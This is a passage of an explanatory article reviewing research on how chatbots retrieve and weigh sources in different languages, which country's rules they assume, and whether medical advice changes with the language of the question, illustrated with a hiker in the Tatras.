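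For English questions, translation into English scored 56, and translation into any of seven other languages scored 33 to 37. For questions in those seven languages, translation into the language of the question scored 39 to 45, but translation into English scored slightly higher, at about 43 to 47. Translation into any third language scored 33 to 39.

These numbers exaggerate how much a third language helps. The measure counts documents that rise and ignores those that fall, so shuffling a long list at random would score about 33. Against that baseline, the retriever clearly favours the query language and English, and hardly favours anything else. The advantage of English may be partly due to the questions, which began as English-language searches with answers in the English Wikipedia.

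If the hiker asks in Lithuanian, a Polish notice is in neither of the favoured languages, and if the hiker asks in English, English pages have both advantages. But neither study tested a commercial search engine, and these engines combine text matching with many other signals. A chatbot can also write its search query in Polish, which would remove much of the problem.

### Whose news do chatbots find?

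In the Latin American study, Kerche and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested commercial systems, varying both the user's location and the language. They took 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each headline into a question a user might plausibly type and to translate the question into Spanish, Portuguese or French.

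The researchers then sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four language models with web search, in a total of 49,207 requests. The requests covered four types of user: a local asking in the local language and a tourist asking in English, both from inside the country, and a member of the diaspora asking in the local language and a foreigner asking in English, both from the United States.

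For local users, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets in each search engine response came from the country where the event took place. The share was lower for all four language models, by between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points, which puts them at very roughly 30% to 38%.

The table shows each model's difference from the average search engine, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

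| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5* | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0* | −0.4* |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

The first column is the only one where all the differences go in the same direction. A tourist would see more domestic news after switching from a search engine to GPT-4o mini, but less after switching to Grok 3. Each comparison is with search engines serving the same type of user, so the +5.9 does not mean that tourists saw more domestic news than locals did.

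In this scheme, the hiker who asks in English from a mountain hut in Poland is a tourist, and one who asks in English from home is close to a foreigner. The results give neither a general reason to prefer a search engine to a chatbot, or the reverse. A Lithuanian speaker who asks in Lithuanian doesn't fit any of the four types, because the study used only the local language and English.

English speakers did get a narrower range of outlets when they switched to a chatbot. The researchers measured variety by calculating the chance that an outlet picked at random from one response would match one picked at random from another. A chance of one in 50 is equivalent to drawing evenly on 50 outlets. For tourists asking about events in one country, Google drew on the equivalent of 65 outlets, Grok 3 on 48, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40, Perplexity Sonar on 39 and GPT-4o mini on 13. A system that repeatedly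 draws on the same few large outlets seems less likely to reach the website of a small park authority, although the study did not test this.

### What a share of domestic news leaves out

The study measured where news came from and did not check whether answers were correct. It is even less informative about warnings, because its main analysis includes only websites classified as news and media, which supplied about 53% of the links collected across the nine countries. Government sites were in a separate category, so the analysis would have excluded an official closure notice even if a model had found it and used it well.

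The share of domestic news also doesn't measure language. Seven of the nine countries use Spanish, and an Argentine newspaper's report on a Peruvian event counts as foreign in Peru even though Peruvians can read it. Conversely, a report in English counts as domestic if a domestic outlet publishes it.

Some foreign sources were probably the best ones available. One sample question listed under Mexico is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest, and one listed under Brazil is about Hamas releasing a hostage. Mexican and Brazilian outlets would add little on these topics.

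The models are also old, and for GPT-4o mini the researchers could see only the sources it cited, not everything it had found. Current chatbots may search more thoroughly. Whichever system did the searching, the share of domestic news was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, and it averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. This finding seems the most likely to hold for hazards, because search can't make up for a lack of local web pages.

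### When only one page has the fact

Suppose the search gives the model both a Polish page and an English page. WALDO, a test by Ki and colleagues, shows what models do with pages in two languages. It uses facts that contributors have added since 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but that are missing from the English article. The researchers turned these facts into about 12,000 questions, each written in both English and the source language.

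The model read both articles in random order and answered in one sentence, citing the article it had used. The researchers then asked the same question in the other language. Because the articles stayed the same, any consistent difference between the answers must have come from the language of the question. For each model, the researchers kept only facts from after its training.

When the English article lacked the fact, the five large commercial models in the test nearly always found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. Three small open models, with about eight billion parameters each, answered correctly less often when the question was in English than when it was in the source language. The difference was 12.1 points for Qwen3, 15.9 for Llama 3.1 and 18.2 for Aya Expanse, which its developers had trained specifically to work in many languages.

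This is encouraging for the hiker if their chatbot is up to date. Models lose accuracy between languages when they answer from memory, but much of that loss seems to disappear when they have the right page. The ECLeKTic result with the correct article supplied also suggested this.

### When two pages disagree

In the second part of the test, a language model changed the fact in the English article. For example, it changed the opening date of the official YouTube channel of the Japanese cartoon character Cinnamoroll from 3 March to 7 April 2023. The other article kept the original date. The researchers again counted how often each model gave the original fact.

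Every model's answers now depended on the language of the question. On average, the models gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in the source language than when it was in English. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the test.

| Source language | Fact missing in English: asked in source language / English | Conflicting fact in English: asked in source language / English |
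| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 100.0% / 96.2% | 81.5% / 20.4% |
| Chinese | 99.3% / 99.3% | 87.5% / 23.9% |
| Japanese | 98.7% / 97.4% | 97.0% / 25.0% |
| Korean | 100.0% / 100.0% | 93.0% / 17.0% |
| Bengali | 95.6% / 99.3% | 88.5% / 19.8% |

The model could evidently read all five languages, since it had no trouble in the second column. When the articles disagreed, its answers mostly followed the one in the language of the question. Its citations showed the same pattern in these cases, as GPT-5.5 cited the English article for 80% of English questions but only 10% of questions in the source language.

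More capable models didn't have smaller gaps. Averaged over the five languages, the gap was about 68 points for GPT-5.5 and about 51 for GPT-4o, which is two years older. The two models answered different sets of questions because their training ended at different times, so this doesn't prove that the problem is getting worse, but it suggests that better reading alone won't solve it.

Ki and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they swapped the facts, so that the English article had the original and the other had the altered version, the preference reversed. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact for 76.5% of English questions and 20.4% of questions in the source language. When both articles agreed, the gap was close to zero for the commercial models. In the small models, article length and order made no consistent difference, and questions about local culture showed no clearly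 different pattern from general ones.

For 100 of the questions, they also added four web pages, two in each language, to the two articles, which made the test slightly more like real web search. GPT-5.5 did almost equally well in both languages when the fact was merely missing from the English article (96.4% and 95.1%), but when there was a conflict, the gap was again 68 points.

### A closure notice and an old guide

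A search might return both a Polish notice from last week, which closes a path after a rockfall, and an English hiking guide from several years ago, which says the path is open all summer. WALDO suggests that the same chatbot would usually answer that the path is closed if asked in Polish and open if asked in English.

If the guide describes the route without mentioning whether it is open, the case is closer to the first part of WALDO, where the English articles didn't contain an answer to the question. A strong model asked "Is this path closed?" would probably report the closure in either language. But the hiker is more likely to ask whether the route is a good one, and the guide does contain an answer to that ("a pleasant half-day walk"). A model could therefore repeat an outdated guide instead of a warning, even when the two don't contradict each other.

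Models could also handle closures better than WALDO's results suggest. Its articles had titles but no publication dates, and both looked like ordinary encyclopedia entries. A model had little basis for choosing between them, so the language of the question may have determined its choice. A closure notice has a date and comes from the authority that runs the park. A model could use either fact to favor the notice, but the test doesn't show how often one would.

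The instructions also limited the answer to one sentence citing one article, so it couldn't say that the sources disagree, which is the most useful answer. A chatbot can tell the hiker that a guide describes the path as open but the park closed it last week. To do that, it has to detect the conflict, then give enough weight to a page the hiker can't read.

The preference can also hurt people who ask in the local language. If an old Polish forum post says the path is open and a newer English page says it is closed, the swapped test suggests that the Polish speaker would get the wrong answer. Who is misled depends on which language has the current information, which for local hazards is usually the local one.

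### A preference for English, or for the language of the question?

*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same lead author, seems at first to have found a different preference. It reported that models prefer to cite English sources. The study used six open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

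The researchers gave each model a question, a set of relevant documents and a sentence that one of the documents supported, and the model had to output that document's number. They then changed the language of the supporting document, left everything else in English and checked whether the model still output the right number. They did this for 792 sentences and eight languages besides English.

All the models did best when the supporting document was in English. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right document for 85.9% of sentences when it was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was lower than in English by about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. This gap was largest when the document was in the middle of the set, so a notice ranked fourth of eight search results may be at a greater disadvantage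 than one at the top.

All the questions in those experiments were in English, though, so the results couldn't show whether the models favoured documents in English or documents in the query language. To find out, the researchers translated the questions into the other eight languages and tried four arrangements of documents. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the supporting document was in the query language and the rest were in English, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

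Models seem to favour documents in the language of the question, which looks like a preference for English whenever the question is in English. This explains the result in that arrangement better than the supporting document standing out as the only one in its language. A French document among English ones also stood out when the question was in English, but it did worse. If this explanation is right, WALDO and *Linguistic Nepotism* mostly report the same finding.

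English may still have an advantage of its own. In the other 20 combinations, some different arrangement did best, and Park and Lee found that retrievers favour English even for questions in other languages. WALDO can't settle this, because one of its two articles and one of its two questions were always in English.

*Linguistic Nepotism* also included a test that resembles a search returning both useful and useless pages. Each model had two documents, one that answered the question and one on a related topic that did not. The models chose correctly less often when the useful document was in another language and the useless one in English than when both were in English. They were more accurate when the languages were reversed. An English trip report that doesn't mention the rockfall could similarly draw a model's attention away from the Polish notice.

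This is probably a smaller problem in the best commercial models. In the first part of WALDO, where the English article didn't help, GPT-5.5 cited the article in the other language for 97.7% of English questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 59.0%.

### A question in a third language

None of these tests covers the Lithuanian hiker's exact case. The question is in Lithuanian, the notice is in Polish and the guide is in English, so neither page matches the language of the question. The model might treat the two pages more evenly, or it might favor the guide because it is more familiar with English.

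Park and Lee provide some indirect evidence. They machine-translated everything a search had returned into a single language and had four models answer from it. The score was the share of three-letter sequences in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. These are the results for Aya Expanse 8B:

| Query language | Documents in the query language | Documents in English | Documents in the other languages |
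| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79.3% | n/a | 61.2% to 76.3% |
| Korean | 49.7% | 38.1% | 25.0% to 26.8% |
| Chinese | 38.3% | 25.6% | 23.6% to 26.6% |

For English questions, documents in French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish were almost as useful as English ones, losing only three or four points. Polish notices may be similarly useful for English questions, since Polish also uses the Latin alphabet. For Korean questions, documents in a third language were much less useful than English ones. For Chinese questions, English and third-language documents were about equally poor.

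The Korean and Chinese figures probably overstate how much the model failed to understand. A right answer in the wrong script would get almost no credit, and the documents came from a small translation program that no doubt made mistakes. The loss should be smaller for Lithuanian, which shares an alphabet with Polish and English. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the commercial models in WALDO read foreign documents far better.

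If a good chatbot fails the Lithuanian hiker, the main cause is more likely to be its search results than trouble reading the Polish notice. The search may never return the notice, or may return it alongside several English pages that describe the path as open. Switching to English wouldn't clearly help, because the search would find English guides more easily and the model would be more likely to rely on them if they conflicted with the notice.

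## Whose country's rules does the answer follow?

A chatbot can have the right fact and still answer for the wrong country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered "911" to a question in Spanish about the national emergency number. That is correct in Mexico and the United States but wrong in Spain, which uses 112. The model had very likely learned both numbers, so better recall would not have helped.

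### Clues to the place

The words of a question are usually the best evidence of which place it is about. A name such as "Tatras" narrows it down to two countries, and less obvious words can help too. To keep a Hebrew question from revealing a country, Mor-Lan and colleagues had translators use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

The language of a query is always available, but it doesn't show which country's rules apply to the person asking. A tourist has to follow the laws of the country they are visiting, and a migrant may ask about local rules in their first language for decades. In a border region such as the Tatras, guessing the country from the language can give the right rules on one side of a ridge and the wrong ones on the other.

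A chatbot provider can often estimate a user's country from their internet connection, and a phone app may have their exact position. This helps when someone is already in the mountains, but it can lead to an answer for the wrong country when they are still planning the trip. If a Lithuanian at home asks which rescue number to save for the Tatras, the language and the location both suggest Lithuania. Only the word "Tatras" indicates otherwise, and because the range spans Poland and Slovakia, the hiker could need either country's number.

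### Which country do models assume?

Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a test called LocQA to find out which country's answer a model gives when the language is the only clue. Its 44 questions cover topics such as the emergency number, the legal drinking age, whether drivers may turn right on a red light and whether carrying pepper spray is illegal. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and recorded the answers for 49 combinations of language and country. This gives 2,156 items (44 × 49), but each model answered only 528 questions (44 × 12), since a single Spanish question covers 20 countries.

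The researchers measured the tilt towards the United States in the other 11 languages:

US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected if the model picked a country at random

The second term accounts for coincidences. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so an answer of "21" in Indonesian may not be based on the American rule. If 911 were the right number in 10 of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries, a model choosing at random among them would answer 911 half the time.

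Mor-Lan and colleagues found that 50% of responses across 32 models included the US answer, compared with 26% expected by chance. The gap ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. It was largest for questions about the state and country, such as those on the emergency number and the drinking age, where 40.6% of responses included the US answer, compared with 10.3% expected by chance. The paper gives no separate results for the emergency number.

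Many of these responses were still correct, because a response counted if even one of the answers it listed was American. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. For example, in reply to a Korean question about the international phone code, a model listed the codes for Korea, the US and Japan and noted that the code depends on the location. The more worrying cases are the 8.7% in which the model chose the US answer over other valid ones, as with 911 in Spanish, and the 6.5% in which the US answer replaced the local one.

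The measure therefore penalises a model for cautiously covering several countries, even though someone who needs an emergency number may be better off with a short list than a single wrong guess. US bias rose after models were trained to follow instructions, and the increase correlated strongly with the number of extra answers they listed (0.95).

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) used a stricter count, recording the country whose rules each answer mainly relied on. They gave seven models from American and Chinese developers 60 short prompts about laws and public services. The prompts were in English and Mandarin Chinese and didn't name a country. The table combines results from the seven models and shows two of the three instructions Wang and Suresh tried.

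| Instruction | Query language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's rules | Several countries, or general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Give only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

When the models were not told to give only one answer, they responded to most English prompts with an answer that was general or covered several countries. With that instruction, the share of English answers relying on US rules tripled. About half the answers to Chinese prompts relied on China's rules in both cases. The prompt's language mattered more than the developer's country, since even models from Chinese developers used US rules for 81% of English prompts when told to give one answer.

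The third instruction, to answer directly and concisely, did not have this effect. So short answers are not necessarily a problem, but an app that requires a single answer may remove the caution a traveller needs.

US rules hardly ever appeared in the Chinese answers, which seems to contradict LocQA's results. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because LocQA counts an American answer even when the model also gives the local one. The two tests also used different questions, and Chinese is only one of LocQA's languages. Both mostly tested models without information about the user's location, so a chatbot that has it could do better.

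Real questions may contain more clues about the asker's country, and many have the same answer everywhere. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put English questions from real chatbot users to three commercial models. In about 9% of cases, the answer defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms although the question didn't indicate a country. Some of the people asking were presumably American, so the default would have suited them.

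Web search did not solve the problem. With search switched on, the overall rate rose to about 13%, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by more than chance. Ceron and colleagues tested only for a decrease, so it is unclear whether the rise was more than chance.

### One language, twenty countries

Even a model that ignores the United States has to choose among the countries that share a language. For this, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of a model's answers by the share expected from random choice. A score above 1 means that the country's answers appear too often. These countries stood out:

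| Query language | Answers appear too often | Answers appear too rarely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, DR Congo, Mali |

Countries with more speakers tended to score higher, but those with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher on average. The number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries, leaving 59% for other causes. DR Congo, for example, scored low despite having tens of millions of French speakers.

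Long lists also distort this measure. If a model lists every valid answer, a country with an unusual rule gets as much credit as one with a common rule, and so appears over-represented. That may have raised the scores of Spain and the United States, whose rules probably differ from those of most Latin American countries. Still, the pattern is a problem for someone in El Salvador who asks in Spanish and gets the Mexican rule, because nothing about the language would make them suspect the answer.

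The benefit of asking in the local language also varies between countries that share it. Romanou and colleagues compared accuracy on regional exam questions in Spanish and in English translation, averaged over 22 models. Across 16 Spanish-speaking countries and territories, accuracy was only 0.2 points higher in Spanish on average. It was 2.3 points higher for Costa Rica, 1.4 for Cuba and 1.1 for Bolivia, but 1.6 points lower for Uruguay and 4.4 lower for Panama.

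Only those five differed from the Spanish average by more than chance, and the Panama figure comes from 40 questions. The exams also varied in subject and difficulty, which may explain some of the differences. Wrong guesses about the country probably don't explain them, because the prompt named the country each question came from. The local language seems to give better access to some countries' facts than to others'.

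### When the prompt states the place

Models do not always answer for the user's country, even when they are told which one it is. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis. Most gave emergency numbers for the United States. Even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half gave the right number.

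This test concerns information that could save a life, but it included few of the chatbots that most people use. Of the 29 chatbots, 24 were intended for mental health care and only five were general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini (Scienceline, 2026).

When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, stronger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the American answer. Stronger models may still have given the American answer less often, since they made fewer mistakes overall. The larger share suggests that defaulting to the American answer is among the last errors to disappear as models improve.

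*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) directly tests whether a model changes its answer when only the country changes. Its benchmark, LocalNewsQA, has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries, all in English. Most name the country, but 1,700, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", leave it out and have different right answers in two countries. The model gets each of these questions twice, once with each country's label, and passes if it rates the labelled country's answer above the other's both times.

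The researchers then trained small models from scratch on news articles. For some models, each article began with its web address, country and continent. The others trained on the same articles without these labels. The table shows how often the models passed.

| Model size | No location in the test prompt | Location in the prompt, no labels in training | Location in the prompt and labels in training |
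| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The zeros are inevitable because the two prompts are identical without a location. Labels in training raised the pass rate by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Stating the location in the prompt and increasing the model size each raised it far more. Even the best of these models failed on three quarters of the pairs.

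Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger accuracy gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points on the questions that don't name the country. Those figures compare models that had location labels in both training and testing with models that had them in neither, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

Another comparison measured how well the models predicted news text and found that the web address alone gave most of the benefit. Many addresses end in a country code such as .pl, so developers may be able to preserve a useful clue just by keeping addresses in the training data. However, models that had trained on no articles from a continent predicted its news worse, with or without labels. A "Poland" label would likewise not supply a warning that is missing from the training data.

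The models tested are far smaller than commercial ones, and the test was only in English. The results are good evidence that having local facts and matching them to the right place are separate abilities, but weak evidence about how often a leading chatbot would fail.

### Asking or guessing

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location when the answer depends on it, or say at the start which country the answer covers. They also warn that frequent questions are a nuisance and can burden newcomers who don't know the official terms. They did not test either approach with users.

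Asking someone who is planning a trip which country they mean takes a few seconds and could prevent a fine or a dangerous mistake. In an emergency, both the delay and a wrong number matter more. Suppose that asking takes 20 seconds and calling a wrong number wastes two minutes. If a chatbot is 90% sure of the country, guessing wastes 12 seconds on average, so it should guess. If it is 70% sure, guessing wastes 36 seconds on average, so it should ask. These numbers are invented, and asking could delay help by far more than 20 seconds if the person has put the phone down or is about to lose signal.

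The chatbot could say that the mountain rescue number in the Polish Tatras is 985, and then ask whether the hiker is on the Slovak side. A hiker in Poland can call at once, and a hiker in Slovakia can see that the number isn't meant for them. If the chatbot gave only "985", a hiker in Slovakia would have no way to tell that it was the wrong number.

OpenAI's help page *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* also avoids delaying people with a question. It gives Americans the 988 crisis line and refers everyone else to directories of local services. Nobody gets a foreign number by mistake, but people outside the United States have to take an extra step during a crisis.

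If the chatbot does ask, it should ask where the person will be when they need the advice. A Lithuanian packing for the Tatras would answer "Where are you?" with "Vilnius", but the chatbot needs to know whether they will be on the Polish or the Slovak side of the mountains.

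## Does medical advice change with the language, and should it?

Medical advice depends only partly on where someone is, whereas the right emergency number depends on it entirely. A drug works the same way in every country, but the age at which health services start offering a cancer test can differ. If a chatbot's medical advice changes with the language of the question, the change could be an error or a sensible response to local care. Most studies have treated it as an error.

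### How large are the differences?

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 2,070 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The questions came from three English collections with reference answers from medical professionals. GPT-3.5 also marked its own answers by comparing them with the reference answers. The table adds up the results from the three collections.

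| Query language | More complete and appropriate than the reference | Less complete and appropriate | Contradicts the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 89.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 79.8% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77.2% | 11.7% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 28.3% | 5.4% |

The paper's headline figure is that GPT-3.5 was 5.82 times as likely to give incorrect answers outside English. That number averages nine ratios, six of which compare against only three English errors. The drop in completeness is better evidence because it involves hundreds of answers. Medical experts checked a sample of the marking and mostly agreed with it, but the researchers could find only one expert for Hindi.

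GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the gap between languages has shrunk in the best models. *Multi-OphthaLingua* (2024) found that GPT-4 still scored 63.4% on eye-care questions in English and 50.6% in Hindi. *HealMed* (2026) provides more recent figures from a benchmark with 1,000 items in each of nine languages. Two medical experts checked every translated item.

On multiple-choice and text-comparison questions, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. The other nine models lost far more. The three specialised medical models among them lost 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training alone doesn't solve the problem. Averaged over all 14 models, scores were 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, but 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

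Gaps of a few points are hard to interpret. When the experts corrected the machine translations, average scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu rose or fell by roughly four to six points, which is about the size of the gap for the commercial models.

Differences in marking can matter even more. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two models answered 30 health questions in six languages and scored lowest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 44% in English and 69% in Korean. But GPT-5.5 marked the English answers and human experts marked the rest, so stricter marking by GPT-5.5 may explain the lower English scores.

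The size of the effect also depends on the task. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, gave four models 2,892 case reports from Brazilian medical journals, in Portuguese and English. The models named the right diagnosis 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points more often in English. Even Sabiá-4, which a Brazilian company built for Portuguese, did 10.7 points better in English. When the models wrote treatment plans, their accuracy scores in the two languages differed by at most half a point.

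Stronger reasoning may reduce the effect of language. OpenAI's o3 was the only model without an overall language effect in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), and the two reasoning models in the Brazilian study had the smallest gaps in diagnosis.

### Contradictions and omissions

Two answers can differ because they conflict or because one leaves something out. Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, looked at which parts of an answer change with the language. They put 426 questions about diseases to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. One question was whether stopping denosumab, a bone drug, raises the risk of spinal fractures. They then used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts and compare each part with the English version.

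The direct answer was inconsistent with the English one in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. Advice to see a professional or follow public health recommendations was inconsistent more often, in 43% to 83% of cases, as were caveats about individual circumstances, in 60% to 86%.

These rates overstate how often the answers conflicted, because the researchers counted partial overlap and missing parts as inconsistent. But omissions can still be harmful. Turkish answers often left out guidelines, caveats or the advice to see a professional, much as a route description might leave out a warning. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct. They also didn't compare answers to two English wordings of the same question, which would have shown how much answers vary within one language.

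*HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) worded 90 women's health questions in six ways each, ranging from clinical to worried or indirect, and translated them into French and Arabic. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, classified each message as routine or a reason to see a doctor. It gave all six versions the same urgency in only 64% of the English cases, 54% of the French and 46% of the Arabic. One version deliberately left out details, so some variation was reasonable, but wording clearly matters within a single language.

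The researchers then trained the model further on medical text in all three languages. The table shows how often the model classified a case as routine when the person should have seen a doctor.

| Version of the model | English | French | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the extra training | 71.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| After training with faulty labels | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| After training with corrected labels | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

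The original model did slightly worse in English than in the other languages. The jump to 99.4% came from a mistake in preparing the training data. A program had labelled each example's urgency by searching for English keywords. In French and Arabic text it missed the words for seeing a doctor, so it labelled most of those examples routine, and the model learned to do the same.

After this training, the model's French and Arabic answers agreed 99.1% of the time, which shows that answers can agree across languages because they are all wrong. The faulty training would have passed a test that measured only consistency between those two languages. The corrected labels also came from a keyword rule, not from clinicians, so none of these figures show how safe the model would be for patients.

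### When the right answer depends on the country

Most of these tests have one right answer for everyone. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) varied both the country and the language. Researchers in Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy and Romania gave ChatGPT-4.5 the same 54 invented cases about bowel cancer screening and follow-up. All four groups asked in English, and the Italian and Romanian groups asked again in their own languages. The team compared the answers with guidelines or accepted practice in each country.

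| Country | Query language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | English | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | English | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Italy | English | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Italy | Italian | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Romania | English | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| Romania | Romanian | 22 | 32 | 0 |

The language made almost no difference to the ratings. All 54 Romanian ratings matched the English ones, and only one Italian rating differed. The country seemed to matter more, but the standard for judging the answers also varied by country. Italy and Romania have no detailed national guidelines for some of the cases, so two surgeons in each country judged the answers. The same advice could therefore have received different ratings in two countries.

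In every country, more than a third of the answers were at least partly wrong. One recommended yearly checks for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed. The guidelines recommend a check every three years, so yearly checks would add two unnecessary procedures in each three-year period.

An older study did find a large difference between languages. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini Ultra 52 patient descriptions and asked for the most likely disease. The model was right 61.5% of the time in English and 46.0% in French, a difference of about eight questions. The patients' locations were the same in both languages.

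In a separate test, the researchers kept the questions in English but changed the patients' location to San Francisco, where the diseases are less likely. Accuracy generally fell, but less when the description included full symptoms and risk factors. The researchers still counted the original disease as the right answer. Part of the fall was reasonable, because a doctor should be slower to suspect a tropical disease in a patient who lives in San Francisco.

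Local diseases are not necessarily hard for a model to diagnose. All four models tested by Souza and colleagues diagnosed 219 Brazilian cases of tropical disease at least as well as the full set of cases, in both languages, although the researchers had expected more errors. For three of the models, the advantage of English was also smaller on the tropical cases. With o3-mini, it fell from 8.1 points on the full set to 4.2.

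However, tuberculosis accounted for 71 of the 219 cases, and English medical literature covers diseases such as dengue and Chagas disease well. The cases are therefore weak evidence about local knowledge, such as advice that a regional health office publishes only in Portuguese.

Snakebite advice depends more on the place, because an antivenom works only against certain venoms. Altamimi, Altamimi and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT's snakebite advice in *Snakebite Advice and Counseling From Artificial Intelligence*. According to a review of such studies, *Large language models in patient education*, ChatGPT-3.5 gave clear general advice on first aid and seeking urgent care but could not account for regional differences in snakes and their venom. The finding is about place, not the language of the question, and newer models may well do better.

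### Should the answer be the same in every language?

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes two positions whose supporters rarely respond to each other.

Some researchers hold that medical answers should follow the scientific evidence, which is the same in every language. Developers of most multilingual medical tests assume this when they translate the questions and keep the original answers. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared Hindi answers with English references. Developers of two other tests took Spanish doctors' exam answers as correct in several languages without consulting doctors elsewhere.

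Bui and colleagues cite Xu and Hu (2026), who found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English. This is a good reason to worry about differences between languages, because underestimating someone's depression doesn't seem like a way of adapting to local care.

Researchers who favor adapting medical advice argue that the right answer can vary between places because guidelines, resources and norms differ. Guidelines can differ even when doctors have access to the same research. For example, to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, the American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. In German-speaking countries, doctors use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age.

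Some researchers go further and want models to cover traditional treatments where many people use them. The case for adaptation is weaker here, because a treatment's popularity is not evidence that it works. A chatbot may still need to know about a local remedy, if only to warn users when it interacts with a prescribed drug.

### An Indian chatbot and HealthBench

A test can favour one country even when all the questions are in one language. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, each with its own marking criteria. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used it to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity developed to give women information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 questions the researchers selected on this subject, and HealthBench's automated grader gave its answers consistently low scores.

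Some of the low-scoring answers looked right for India:

- **Breastfeeding in public.** Myna Bolo said that no law forbids it and suggested using a shawl for privacy. The criterion required a mention of American laws and of differences between countries.
- **Fish during pregnancy.** It recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla. The criterion expected fish that are mostly sold in the United States.
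- **The cost of a contraceptive coil.** It said that public hospitals fit coils for free and gave pharmacy prices in rupees. The criterion expected American insurance cover and a price in dollars.
- **Depression after childbirth.** It suggested home remedies and seeing a doctor. The criterion expected examples of medication, such as sertraline or zuranolone. Dey and colleagues object that the medicines it named are not available in India, at least without a prescription.

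Some of HealthBench's criteria are reasonable. The question about breastfeeding didn't name a country, so a general chatbot would do well to mention that laws differ. Myna Bolo's developers know that its users are in Mumbai, but the grader didn't. Some criteria also concern dangers that are the same everywhere, such as the harm mercury does to an unborn child. If high-mercury fish are sold in Mumbai, women there need to know which ones to avoid.

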